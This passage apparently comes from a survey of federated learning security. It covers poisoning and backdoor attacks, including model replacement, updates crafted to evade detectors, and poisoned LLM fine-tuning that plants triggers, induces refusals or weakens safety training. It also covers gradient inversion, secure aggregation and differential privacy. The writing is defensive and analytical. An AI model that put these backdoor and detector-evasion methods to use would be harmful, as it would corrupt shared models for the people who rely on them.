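The server can't simply reject updates that look strange. Federated learning is useful because it includes people whose data differ from everyone else's, and their updates look strange too. Many systems also use secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server.

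### False data and false numbers

An attacker can corrupt an update in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the client's training data, for example by mislabeling photos, and the client's software trains on it as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the software and can send any numbers as the update.

Model poisoning is stronger than data poisoning because the attacker can submit updates that normal training can't produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient, which training uses to adjust the model, is always 0 or 1 for each input. False data can't make this gradient 50, but an attacker who writes the update directly can enter any number.

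However, model poisoning requires more access than data poisoning. The attacker has to compromise the phone's software and keep control of it, whereas anyone can poison the data by typing nonsense into their own keyboard.

### Lower accuracy or a hidden trigger

In an untargeted attack, which threatens availability, the attacker tries to make the model worse for everyone, perhaps to harm a competitor. A backdoor threatens integrity, because the model works normally except when the input contains a trigger.

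In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made an image model label cars with racing stripes as birds and a word-prediction model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Both triggers can occur without the attacker's help. A person who types that phrase sees the attacker's advertisement even if nobody has tampered with their phone.

### How one client can replace the model

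The researchers call their method model replacement. They write the server's step as

G_new = G + (η / n) · Σ (L_i − G)

where G is the current model, L_i is the version from client i, and the sum covers the clients in the round. The total number of clients is n, and η is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the model moves in each round.

Suppose an attacker controls one of these clients and wants the new model to be X, which does the normal task well but contains a backdoor. Let S be the sum of the honest clients' changes. The attacker needs to send a version L_a for which

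X = G + (η / n) · (L_a − G + S)

Solving for L_a gives

L_a = G + (n / η) · (X − G) − S

The attacker usually doesn't know S, so it leaves S out and sends G + (n / η) · (X − G). It multiplies the change it wants, X − G, by n/η so that the server's averaging shrinks the change back to its original size.

Putting this into the server's formula gives G_new = X + (η / n) · S. The attacker gets its chosen model plus the honest clients' usual step. The approximation is good when that step is small, as it is near the end of training, when the honest changes mostly cancel out. Early in training, the step is large and can overwrite the backdoor. The derivation also assumes that the server accepts updates of any size.

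Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, had already proved the exact version. If one participant knows what the others will send, it can make any weighted average come out as anything it wants. ("Byzantine" is the usual term for participants that may behave in any way at all.)

In both main experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the number of clients divided by the server's learning rate (n/η) was 100. The image test had 100 clients and a rate of 1, and the word-prediction test had about 80,000 clients and a rate of 800. After one attacker took part in one round, the model responded to the trigger as the attacker intended almost 100 percent of the time, and its accuracy on the normal task did not change. Data poisoning by a single client in a single round had no effect.

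An attacker who controls more clients takes part in more training rounds, which keeps the backdoor from fading. On the word-prediction task, the attacker needed 0.01 percent of the clients, or 8 of 80,000, for the trigger to work half the time on average. Data poisoning needed far more clients, but the paper gives inconsistent figures: 400 in one place and 2.5 percent (about 2,000) in another.

How long a backdoor lasts depends on its trigger. One triggered by the common words "like driving" faded sooner than most but still worked for more than 20 rounds. Honest clients probably type common phrases themselves, so their training overwrites the planted answer. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade, and describes model replacement as highly effective but hard to carry out in real deployments.

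### Replacing the average

The obvious answer to an update 100 times too large is to stop using a plain average. Researchers have proposed many robust aggregation rules, which limit what a few bad updates can do. Four of them are:

- **Clipping**, or norm-bounding, shrinks any update whose overall size exceeds a limit, then takes the average.
- **The median** takes the middle value for each parameter separately.
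- **The trimmed mean** removes the highest and lowest few values for each parameter and averages the rest.
- **Krum** picks one client's whole update, the one closest to its neighbours.

If m clients take part and at most f of them are malicious, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its m − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and the server uses the update with the lowest total. Blanchard and colleagues ignore the more distant updates because two attackers could otherwise work together. One would send an extreme update to shift the centre of the group, and the other would send an update at the new centre, which the server would then choose.

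If nine honest clients send updates of +0.1 to a model with a single parameter and an attacker sends −5, the mean is (0.9 − 5) / 10 = −0.41, so one client has reversed the direction of training. The median is 0.1. With a clipping limit of 0.2, the attacker's −5 becomes −0.2 and the mean is (0.9 − 0.2) / 10 = 0.07. Krum, set up for one attacker, adds up each update's squared distances to its seven nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest total. An honest client's total is 0 and the attacker's is 7 × 5.1², or about 182, so Krum picks 0.1.

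Now suppose that nobody is attacking, but three of the ten clients belong to people who write in a dialect. The parameter controls how readily the keyboard suggests a dialect word. Those three clients send +1 and the other seven send +0.1.

| Rule | Nine honest clients and one attacker | Seven typical clients and three dialect speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.41 | 0.37 |
| Clipping to 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
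| Median | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Trimmed mean, one value removed from each end | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Krum, set up for one attacker | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The median and Krum remove the dialect speakers' influence completely, and clipping removes most of it. The trimmed mean keeps more of it here, but only because it is set to guard against a single attacker. If it removed three values from each end, it would also give 0.1.

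### What unusual data cost

This loss also appears in real models. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their word-prediction model without an attacker, its accuracy was 19.3 percent with the plain average and 16.2 percent with the median. Shejwalkar and colleagues trained an image model on 1,000 clients with different kinds of data, also without an attacker. Its accuracy was 86.6 percent with the plain average, and the same with clipping or the trimmed mean. It fell to 84.2 percent with the median and 46.9 percent with Krum. Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum would choose, reached 86.2 percent.

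Krum probably does so badly because it keeps only one update in each round. Its proof also assumes that honest clients draw their data from the same source, so that their updates differ only by chance, which isn't true of phones used by different people. Practitioners preferred Multi-Krum for years before Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave what they describe as the first proof that it is robust.

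Varied data also give an attacker more room to hide. In an attack called Little Is Enough, the attacker estimates the honest clients' average update and its standard deviation σ, then sends

average + z · σ

where z is small enough for the update to pass as honest. The more the honest clients differ, the larger σ is and the further the attacker can push the model. The scattered updates also make Krum easy to fool. With 1,000 clients in a round, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a tiny share of attackers could send nearly identical updates close to the current model. These formed the densest group, so Krum usually chose one of them. It then used that update alone, which meant the attacker didn't even need to scale it up.

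The same researchers trained backdoored models to look normal to a detector. They added a penalty to the attacker's training for anything the detector would flag as unusual, and the resulting updates passed several checks a defender might plausibly use.

Clipping with added noise stopped the backdoors only at settings that also made the model much less accurate. At milder settings, the attack still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5 percent of the clients in a round. Researchers have long disputed whether an attacker could control that many.

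### How many clients can an attacker control?

Papers on untargeted attacks commonly assume that 20 to 50 percent of clients are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that this is absurd for a product like Gboard, which has about a billion installations, because an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to reach 25 percent. They consider 0.1 percent a realistic maximum for data poisoning and 0.01 percent for model poisoning.

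Their case rests largely on the expense and difficulty of the attack. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and break into them, rent a network of hacked phones, or build one. The attacker would then have to avoid anti-malware tools and keep up with changes to the app. Anyone who could do all this might earn more by stealing passwords. An insider at the app's maker could reach a larger share of the phones, but would probably also be able to take over the server.

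The argument works well against an attacker who controls 25 percent of the phones, which would cost over $6 billion at $25 each. It is a weaker reason to ignore an attacker who controls 0.01 percent, because a government could afford the 100,000 phones needed, which would cost $2.5 million, plus the cost of the engineers.

In simulations at these realistic shares, clipping, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean kept accuracy loss to about one percentage point or less on all three datasets. Clipping did as well as the more complicated rules and needs hardly more computation than a plain average. Limiting how much data each client may contribute was also highly effective against data poisoning.

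The claim that even a plain average is highly robust has weaker support. The paper's introduction reports that when 0.01 percent of clients sent false updates, accuracy fell from 86.6 to 82.9 percent on images and from 85.4 to 76.4 percent on shopping data. For handwriting, the introduction reports a fall of ten points, but the results section reports a fall of about two.

The researchers also scored each attack by the highest accuracy the model reached. They acknowledge that one huge update can ruin a model trained by plain averaging, so these scores may partly reflect good versions from before the attacker first took part. Such a crude attack would be easy to notice, and an operator who had saved those versions could restore one.

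Plain averaging withstands attacks only because the server picks few clients per round. If 0.01 percent of clients are malicious, a round of 50 has about a 0.5 percent chance of including at least one. But the paper mentions production rounds of up to 5,000 clients, where the chance is about 39 percent.

Two of the four researchers worked at Google, so they knew production systems well but also had a stake in the answer. Later work partly supports them. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested known attacks under more practical conditions and found that the usual experiments often overstate the danger. Several attacks that had seemed reliable stopped working or visibly damaged the model's normal performance. They also calculated how many clients an attacker must control to meet some earlier assumptions. If a server picks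 10 of 100 clients per round, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to be 99 percent certain of having at least four in a round.

Critics reply that an attacker doesn't need real phones. *XFED* (2026) describes earlier attacks that use fake clients, programs that imitate phones and could make up about 20 percent of participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues had assumed that a production system keeps such fakes out, and *XFED* accepts that strict checks on who may join can limit this route. It proposes instead that malware on real devices could corrupt updates without the devices contacting each other, which would make a large attack easier to organise. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) combines the two routes in an attack that breaks into a few real phones and uses their data to generate realistic data for many fake ones.

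Others, such as *BadSampler* (2024), accept the realistic limits and try to attack within them. But researchers disagree on what the limits are. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) treats up to 5 percent for data poisoning and 1 percent for model poisoning as realistic, which is 50 and 100 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues allow, respectively.

Backdoors are the biggest gap in the reassuring argument, because Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks. They concede in an appendix that simple data poisoning can plant a backdoor despite the best defences. In the word-prediction test, 8 of the 80,000 clients were attackers, or 0.01 percent, which is within the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. That test used a plain average, and clipping would make the attack harder. For a phone keyboard, it seems reasonable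 to expect clipping to prevent a general loss of accuracy, but not to stop every backdoor.

### Fine-tuning language models together

The percentages for phones mean little when a few organisations train a model together. If ten hospitals fine-tune a language model on their records, one dishonest hospital is 10 percent of the clients, and the server usually includes all ten in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely here because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. They also found that untargeted data poisoning had no effect in such groups. Their argument therefore depends on trust between the members and again leaves out backdoors.

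*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors in this setting. Ten clients, up to four of them malicious, fine-tuned models with about seven billion parameters. As is common, the clients trained only a small set of added parameters (about 17 million for Llama 2). The paper tested five kinds of backdoor with four aims, and compared plain averaging with its own defence and two existing ones, FLAME and FreqFed. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the five backdoors for Llama 2.

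| Attacker's aim | Plain average, no trigger | Plain average, with trigger | FLAME, with trigger | FedGraph, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative answers on a topic | 0–3% | 44–92% | 49–88% | 0% |
| Refusing to answer | 0–1% | 40–91% | 39–89% | 0–18% |
| Wrong sentiment labels | 37–51% | 67–74% | 73–80% | 37–46% |
| Answering harmful requests | 40–47% | 43–57% | 37–55% | 1–21% |

FLAME barely helped, and FreqFed did no better. Both defenses look for updates that differ from the rest, but honest updates to a language model vary so much that malicious ones don't stand out.

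In the last row, the malicious clients weakened the model's safety training for everyone rather than creating a true backdoor. The model answered harmful requests about as often without the trigger as with it. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes a similar attack in which the malicious clients follow the normal training procedure but use harmful examples. Checking that the training software is genuine wouldn't stop them, because they don't need to falsify their updates.

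FedGraph detects malicious clients by comparing the updates that clients send. Malicious clients share a goal, so their updates resemble each other more than honest clients' updates do. The server links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates is above 0.8, then describes each client by its position in the resulting network, such as how many links it has and how close it is to all the others. A clustering algorithm finds the largest group, which must include more than half of the clients, and the server ignores everyone outside it. On average, FedGraph caught 95.5 percent of malicious clients and wrongly excluded 2.33 percent of honest ones.

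This is nearly the opposite of Krum, which favors updates that agree with each other. The results are impressive, but the abstract's claim that attacks consistently fall below 10 percent doesn't match the table. The sentiment figures overstate the attacks' success, because under FedGraph the model gave the attacker's label 34 to 45 percent of the time even without a trigger. The refusal attacks that still worked 15 and 18 percent of the time are clearer exceptions to the claim.

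An attacker who knows about FedGraph could try to make updates from the clients they control less alike, for instance by giving each client a different trigger. The method also depends on honest members having varied data, so it might mistake two hospitals with very similar patients for colluding attackers.

### Systems in use

Bagdasaryan, Shejwalkar and their colleagues simulated clients with public data, since companies don't release the data from real federated systems. An operator therefore can't use their success rates to estimate how often anyone attacks a live system.

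Chen, Zhao and colleagues list 14 platforms for federated learning, nine of them from industry. Eleven of the 14, including those from Google, Microsoft and WeBank, have no stated protection against poisoned updates. IBM's platform offers Krum, the rule that cut accuracy by 40 points in the test without an attack. Some of the platforms are only for simulations, and a company can add its own checks to any of them, so the list gives some idea of how well prepared operators are but doesn't show how a particular product works.

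A lack of reported attacks would also be weak evidence of safety. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that if an attack holds a model at 80 percent accuracy when it could have reached 85, the model's operator has nothing to compare that result with and may assume that 80 percent is the best the model can do. A backdoor is even harder to notice because it doesn't lower the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

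## What model updates reveal in federated learning

The server in federated learning can be an attacker too. Each client computes its update from its raw training data, and the update sometimes contains enough information for the server to reconstruct that data. Operators often promise privacy because the raw data never leave the phone or the hospital, but keeping them there does not prevent this kind of reconstruction.

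Two Swedish healthcare providers ran a federated learning pilot to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the model weights they shared might expose sensitive information, and the pilot ended without an extension (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025, *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*).

### Dividing one gradient by another

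The simplest leak needs only a division. A unit in a linear (or "fully connected") layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds a bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

To train the unit, the client computes gradients, which measure how the model's loss changes with each parameter. If δ is the error at this unit (the change in the loss per unit of z), then

gradient for w = δ · x  and  gradient for b = δ

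The server can recover the input to a neuron in a fully connected layer by dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient. If the input is (3, 5) and the neuron's error is 0.2, the client sends a weight gradient of (0.6, 1.0) and a bias gradient of 0.2, and the server divides to get (3, 5). In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved that the input to any network made only of fully connected layers with biases can be recovered exactly, as long as every layer has at least one nonzero error.

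The division no longer recovers the client's input when the same update includes a second example. Suppose the client also trains on (9, 2) with an error of 0.1. The gradients add up to (1.5, 1.2) and 0.3, so dividing them gives the server (5, 4), a weighted average of the two inputs that matches neither.

Other parts of a model also leak information directly. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) points out that a language model's embedding layer has nonzero gradients only for words in the client's text, so the server can list those words, though not their order. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) shows that the gradients of an ordinary classifier reveal the correct label, because for a single example the error in the last layer is negative only for the correct class.

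### Guessing until the gradients match

Most image models don't start with a linear layer, so division recovers only their internal features. Zhu and colleagues introduced a more general method, gradient inversion. The server starts with random noise as its guess, computes the gradient that this guess would produce, and adjusts the guess to bring that gradient closer to the client's:

x̂ = arg minₓ′ ‖ ∇L(x′, y′) − ∇L(x, y) ‖²

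Here x and y are the client's input and label, x′ and y′ are the guesses, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The server can do this because it has the model and the client's gradient.

The method recovered small images almost exactly and sentences nearly word for word. But the researchers used networks with random initial weights, removed some standard components from the image model, and tested batches of at most eight images.

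Geiping and colleagues tested an attack under conditions closer to normal training. They recovered recognisable photographs, one at a time, from the gradients of a trained 152-layer network by comparing only the direction of the gradients and penalising noisy guesses. When a client averaged the gradients of 100 small images, only a few of the reconstructions were recognisable. The leak also varied between photographs, with two pictures of a fish coming out clearly and one of a black swan revealing almost nothing. An average score can therefore hide a serious leak for a few people.

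*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same attack more widely. Larger batches, higher resolution, more complex networks, longer training and repeated labels all made it less successful. A single image was harder to recover from a 50-layer network than a batch of 64 images from an 18-layer one. Geiping and colleagues had found that depth made little difference, so neither result can be assumed to hold for other models.

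The two groups also disagree about whether taking several local training steps before sending an update protects clients. Geiping and colleagues recovered an image after 100 local steps, though from an untrained network. Guo and colleagues conclude that local training resists the attack by itself. In one of their tests, clients went through their data five times in batches of 16. Reconstructions scored 0.13 for similarity (1 means identical) when the server treated the update as a single gradient, but 0.53 when it had the training settings and could simulate the client's steps. The operator usually chooses those settings, so the higher score seems more relevant. A score of 0.53 still means a poor image, but local steps protect clients less than Guo and colleagues' conclusion suggests.

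### Modern image models and text

*Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) found that some attacks became much weaker without their strong assumptions. Valadi and colleagues tested five modern image models at normal resolution, and made the attack easier by using one image per update and revealing its label. Only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, and with two images in the batch the attack recovered only noise. Three object detectors also resisted attack when clients trained them in the usual way.

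Small design choices greatly affected leakage. An 18-layer network leaked when it normalised values before each convolution but resisted when it normalised them afterwards, although both versions were the same size.

These results are reassuring for large image models, but Valadi and colleagues tested only one target per setting. They also warn that medical imaging often uses small networks and low resolution, which resemble the cases where their attack worked. They did not test tables of patient data, which the Swedish heart-failure project used. Models for such tables often begin with a linear layer, whose inputs an attacker can recover by simple division.

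They also excluded attackers who use an image generator to fill in information missing from the gradients. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) showed that such a generator helps, and that a server without one can train it on the gradients it receives during training. However, a realistic picture isn't proof of a leak. When Guo and colleagues gave one generator-based attack random noise instead of real gradients, it still produced images of the right kind of object, because it had the label.

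Clients that fine-tune a large model often share gradients for only a small set of added parameters. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) explains that this makes reconstruction more ambiguous, but that a generator helps by giving the attacker a plausible first guess. In tests by Guo and colleagues, attacks on such updates recovered small images but failed on large ones.

Text seems to be more exposed than images, because a language model reads tokens from a fixed list, while pixels can take many values and combine in a vast number of ways. The gradient of the model's first attention layer is a combination of the embeddings of the client's tokens, so the server can test whether each token on the list could have contributed to it. DAGER, an attack from 2024, recovered whole batches of text exactly in this way. It becomes slow and unreliable with many or long texts, because their embeddings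 together cover so many directions that almost any token passes this test.

In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) get around this by narrowing the search in stages. Their method picks likely tokens, builds candidate sentences from them, and computes the gradient each would produce. It then looks for a small set of sentences whose gradients add up to what the server received. In one batch of four film reviews, a client's text complained about a sequel's "lack of choreography". DAGER returned "lack of money", while the new method recovered the phrase correctly. The new method recovered some meaningful text even from batches of 128.

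Li and Li tested models of up to eight billion parameters. Their main experiments used a single training step, and they left a full test of differential privacy for later work. Even so, a large batch is not enough to protect text.

An update can still reveal private information when reconstruction fails. Geiping and colleagues cite attacks that infer only an attribute, such as whether the person in a photo wears a hat. Other attacks test whether a particular record was in the batch, the same kind of membership inference that works against a document store.

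### A server that changes the model

All these attacks assume a semi-honest server, which follows the protocol and studies what it receives. A malicious server can also send out a model designed to leak client data. *Robbing the Fed* (2021) adds a linear layer at the start of the network. Each unit in this layer responds to a simple property of the input, such as brightness, but has a different cutoff, so a bright image activates more units than a dark one.

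The server can then undo the mixing that protects a batch. In the earlier example, one unit responded to both inputs and gave gradients of (1.5, 1.2) and 0.3. Suppose a second unit, with a higher cutoff, responds only to (9, 2) and gives (0.9, 0.2) and 0.1. Subtracting these from the first unit's gradients leaves (0.6, 1.0) and 0.2, and dividing (0.6, 1.0) by 0.2 again gives the other input, (3, 5). The subtraction is exact because the server designs the layer so that an input causes the same error at every unit it activates.

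With 1,000 such units, Guo and colleagues recovered 60 or 61 of 64 images from a single batch, depending on the dataset. Using larger images did not protect the client.

An added layer is easy to spot, so later attacks change only the weights. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2021) reports exact recovery of more than half of the photographs and more than 65 percent of the film reviews in batches of 100. The attack in *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification* (2022) isolates one example from a batch of any size. According to Guo and colleagues, the server lowers the model's confidence in a chosen class, so that an example of that class dominates the gradient.

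Researchers disagree about how much of a threat this is. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* that clients can detect even recent, supposedly stealthy attacks from improbable weights and odd changes in the loss and gradients. *Hear No Evil* (2025) concludes that checking the parameters before training starts keeps these attacks from being a serious threat to practical systems.

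That conclusion depends on who writes the client's software. Hospitals that run their own software can inspect every model before using it. A phone user usually can't, and the company that runs the server often also writes the app. A dishonest company could leave out the check or make the app upload the data directly. Detection is more useful where an independent party supplies the client software and the server's operator can change only the model.

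### Adding up updates without seeing them

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but no single update. Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published the best-known protocol in 2017. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 hold the values 4, 7 and 2. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 10, clients 1 and 3 share 3, and clients 2 and 3 share 6.

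| Client | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | + 10 + 3 | 17 |
| 2 | 7 | − 10 + 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | − 3 − 6 | −7 |
| Sum | 13 | 0 | 13 |

In practice, a mask is a list with one number for each parameter. Two clients can both generate the same list from a short shared secret, so they don't have to send it to each other. The arithmetic also wraps around at a fixed number, like a clock, which makes every masked value equally likely and so hides the update's size. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) uses 2³² as the fixed number.

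Phones often lose their connection, and then the masks no longer cancel. If client 3 disconnects before sending its value, the server has 17 + 3 = 20, though the remaining updates add up to 11. To allow for this, each client splits its secret key into shares in advance and gives them to the others. If enough clients send the server their shares of client 3's key, the server can reconstruct client 3's masks, 3 and 6, and subtract them to get 11.

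This repair creates a new weakness. Client 3 may only be slow, or the server may falsely claim that it dropped out. If the server has both client 3's pairwise masks and the value it sent, it can compute −7 + 3 + 6 = 2, which is client 3's update. As *FederBoost* (2020) explains, the protocol therefore gives every client a second mask of its own. If client 3's second mask is 5, it sends −2 instead of −7. For each client, the server may request shares of either the pairwise secret or the second mask, and honest clients never reveal both. A server that lied about client 3 would get only −2 + 3 + 6 = 7, so the second mask would still hide the update.

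Colluding clients can pool their shares. *LightSecAgg* (2021) gives the condition under which the protocol works with N clients, of whom D may drop out and T may collude:

N − D > T

The clients who remain must hold enough shares to repair the sum, and the colluders must hold too few to do it alone. With 100 clients and up to 30 dropouts, the protocol can tolerate at most 69 colluders. Preparing for more dropouts therefore means tolerating fewer colluders. *LightSecAgg* notes that the server's work on masks takes up most of the running time and grows with the square of the number of clients.

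No masking protocol can protect a client if everyone else is dishonest. If clients 1 and 2 work for the server, it can subtract their updates, 4 and 7, from the total of 13 to find that the remaining client's update is 2. A server that can invent fake clients could do this to any client.

The sum of the clients' gradients can also leak text. If ten clients each send the gradient of eight texts, the sum is equivalent to the gradient of one batch of 80. Li and Li recovered some text from larger batches than that. The server would not know which client the text came from, but the text itself might reveal it.

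### Sending each client a different model

A malicious server can also defeat secure aggregation without breaking its cryptography. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021), the server sends different models to different clients in the same round. Suppose it gives clients 1 and 2 a model whose gradients are always zero, and gives client 3 the normal one. The first two contribute 0 instead of 4 and 7. The masks cancel as usual, so the sum equals client 3's update, 2. The server recovers the target's exact update however many clients take part.

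*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends that clients check that they all received the same model. They could compare short fingerprints of the model, provided the server can't alter the fingerprints in transit. This check would stop the attack with zero gradients, but not one in which every client receives the same rigged model, so clients also need to inspect the model.

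### Privacy against inspection

Secure aggregation conflicts with the defences against poisoned updates. Krum, the median and FedGraph all compare individual updates, which the server can no longer see. The server also can't clip a large update, because it can't measure the update's size. To contribute 1,000 instead of 2, client 3 sends 1,000 − 3 − 6 = 991. The sum rises to 1,011, and with real masks the 991 would look as random as any other number. *SAFELearning* (2021) also notes that an attacker behind the masks can submit any parameters.

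An operator can write clipping into the client's software, but an attacker who has taken over that software can remove it. The server can instead require a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces it that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *RoFL* (2021), each client commits to the parameters of its update in a form that hides them but prevents the client from changing them later, then proves that the update's size is within a limit.

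These proofs greatly increase the amount of data clients send. For a model with 262,000 parameters, each client sent 75 MB when the limit applied to the overall size of the update, 72 times as much as without protection. When the limit applied to each parameter separately, each client sent 51 MB, or 48 times as much. The computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters. If the traffic does too, the 17 million added parameters in the FedGraph tests would need nearly 5 GB per client per round, which hospitals might accept but phone users wouldn't.

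Checking a random sample of parameters takes less computation than checking all of them. If an attack has to push at least 0.5 percent of the parameters over the limit, the chance that n random checks miss all of them is about 0.995ⁿ. *RoFL* allows a failure chance of one in 100 million, which requires about 3,700 checks. An attack that pushes fewer parameters over the limit could go undetected.

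Newer designs reduce the overhead in other ways. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) combines the checks into one proof whose size grows only logarithmically, and *Armadillo* (2025) proves that encrypted updates stay within limits. A short proof can still take a client a long time to compute. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that practical systems keep the statements to be proved simple to reduce the clients' work.

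Even a free proof would only restore clipping, which doesn't stop every backdoor.

*SLVR* (2025) allows a fuller inspection by splitting each update into shares held by several computers, which jointly check the update without seeing it (the next section explains how). They compare each update's size with the median and test its accuracy on other clients' data. The accuracy test can catch a small but damaging update. However, the checks would probably miss a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged, and they might reject a client with unusual data. The design also fails if the computers pool their shares.

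A compromise with less overhead is to sum updates in small random groups and let the server inspect each group's total. Smaller groups make a poisoned update easier to notice but reveal more about each client's update.

### What differential privacy adds, and its price

Secure aggregation hides who contributed what, but it doesn't limit what the sum or the finished model reveals. Differential privacy does. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person and any set of outcomes S,

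P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, one person's participation can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. The guarantee holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, which is why Geiping and colleagues considered it the only way to guarantee security.

To achieve this in federated learning, the system clips every update to a fixed size and adds random noise in proportion to that size. How much accuracy this loses depends on how many clients take part and who adds the noise. The table shows how much noise remains in each parameter of the average if the guarantee requires noise with a standard deviation of 1.

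| Who adds the noise | 10 clients | 10,000 clients | Whom a client has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server, to the sum | 0.1 | 0.0001 | The server |
| Each client, in full | 0.32 | 0.01 | Nobody else |
| Each client adds a part, with secure aggregation | 0.1 | 0.0001 | Enough of the other clients |

The third method gives the accuracy of the first without trusting the server with individual updates, which is the best reason to combine the two techniques. However, it requires the other clients to add their share of the noise. If half of them don't, the guarantee is weaker than the operator claims.

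Zhu and colleagues measured how noise affected an image model that was 76.3 percent accurate without it. Noise with a variance of 0.001 reduced accuracy to 73.3 percent but did not stop their attack. A variance of 0.01 stopped the attack but reduced accuracy to 45.3 percent. They added the noise without clipping or calculating ε, so these figures don't measure the accuracy lost under a formal privacy guarantee. Huang and colleagues found that combinations of other defences could stop the best attacks of 2021 with little loss of accuracy, but those defences may not stop later attacks.

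For a phone keyboard, noise can hide everything one user typed with little loss of accuracy, because thousands of other users' updates dilute the noise. With only ten hospitals, hiding a whole hospital's contribution would make the model much less accurate. Each hospital can instead protect individual patients by adding noise while it trains on its own thousands of records. Its updates may still reveal facts about the hospital as a whole, such as an unusually high death rate after a certain operation.

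## Computing on encrypted data

A hospital that trains a model through federated learning keeps its records on its own systems, but one that uses a model hosted elsewhere has to send out each patient's data. Suppose a clinic wants a company's hosted model to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis from 20 blood values. The clinic doesn't want the company to see the values, and the company doesn't want the clinic to copy its model. Ordinary encryption protects the values in transit and on the company's disks, but the server has to decrypt them before the model can use them.

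Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted values without decrypting them. In secure multi-party computation, a clinic and a company can calculate a score together without showing each other their inputs. A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows the clinic that the company ran a particular model, without revealing the model's parameters.

### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

With homomorphic encryption, the clinic encrypts the blood values with a key that it keeps. The server runs the model on the encrypted values and gets an encrypted score, which only the clinic can decrypt.

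A toy version with small numbers shows how this is possible. All arithmetic wraps around at 97, and the clinic's secret key is s = 5. To encrypt a message m, the clinic picks a random number a and a small random error e, and sends the pair (a, b), where

b = m + e − a · s (mod 97)

To decrypt a pair, the clinic computes a · s + b, which gives m + e.

If the message is 22, the error 1 and a = 12, then b = 23 − 60 = −37, which wraps around to 60. The clinic encrypts a second message, 9, with an error of 1 and a = 7, and gets the pair (7, 72). The server doesn't know the key, but it can add the two pairs to get (19, 35). The clinic decrypts this as 19 · 5 + 35 = 130, or 33 after wrapping around. That is the sum of the messages, 31, plus a total error of 2.

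The errors protect the key. Without them, anyone who knew a single message could solve the equation for s. A real key has thousands of numbers, and the scheme is secure as long as nobody can efficiently solve a large set of equations that each contain a small unknown error.

The errors also grow with every operation. The usual remedy, as Li and Micciancio (2021) explain in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, is to multiply each message by a factor more than twice as large as the error, so that rounding after decryption removes the error. Long calculations need either an enormous factor or a step called bootstrapping, which shrinks the error but takes up most of the running time. CKKS, a scheme widely used for machine learning, leaves out the rounding and treats the error as part of an approximate result, since measurements such as blood values are inexact anyway.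 Long calculations then take much less computation.

The company learns neither the blood values nor the score, as long as the clinic keeps its key secret. But the encryption does not ensure that the company runs the right model.

### Splitting every number in two

Multi-party protocols often use additive secret sharing, which splits a number x into two shares, x − r and r, where r is random. With arithmetic that wraps around at 97, the clinic could split a blood value of 40 into 66 and 71. Each share alone looks random, so the clinic can send one to the company. After each layer of the network, the clinic and the company hold shares of that layer's output. At the end, the company sends its share of the score to the clinic.

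Weighted sums are fairly easy to compute this way. It is harder to compute the steps between them, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For these steps, many protocols use a garbled circuit, a small logic circuit that one party encrypts and the other evaluates without seeing the values inside. According to *CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026), garbled circuits take several orders of magnitude more computation and communication than the weighted sums.

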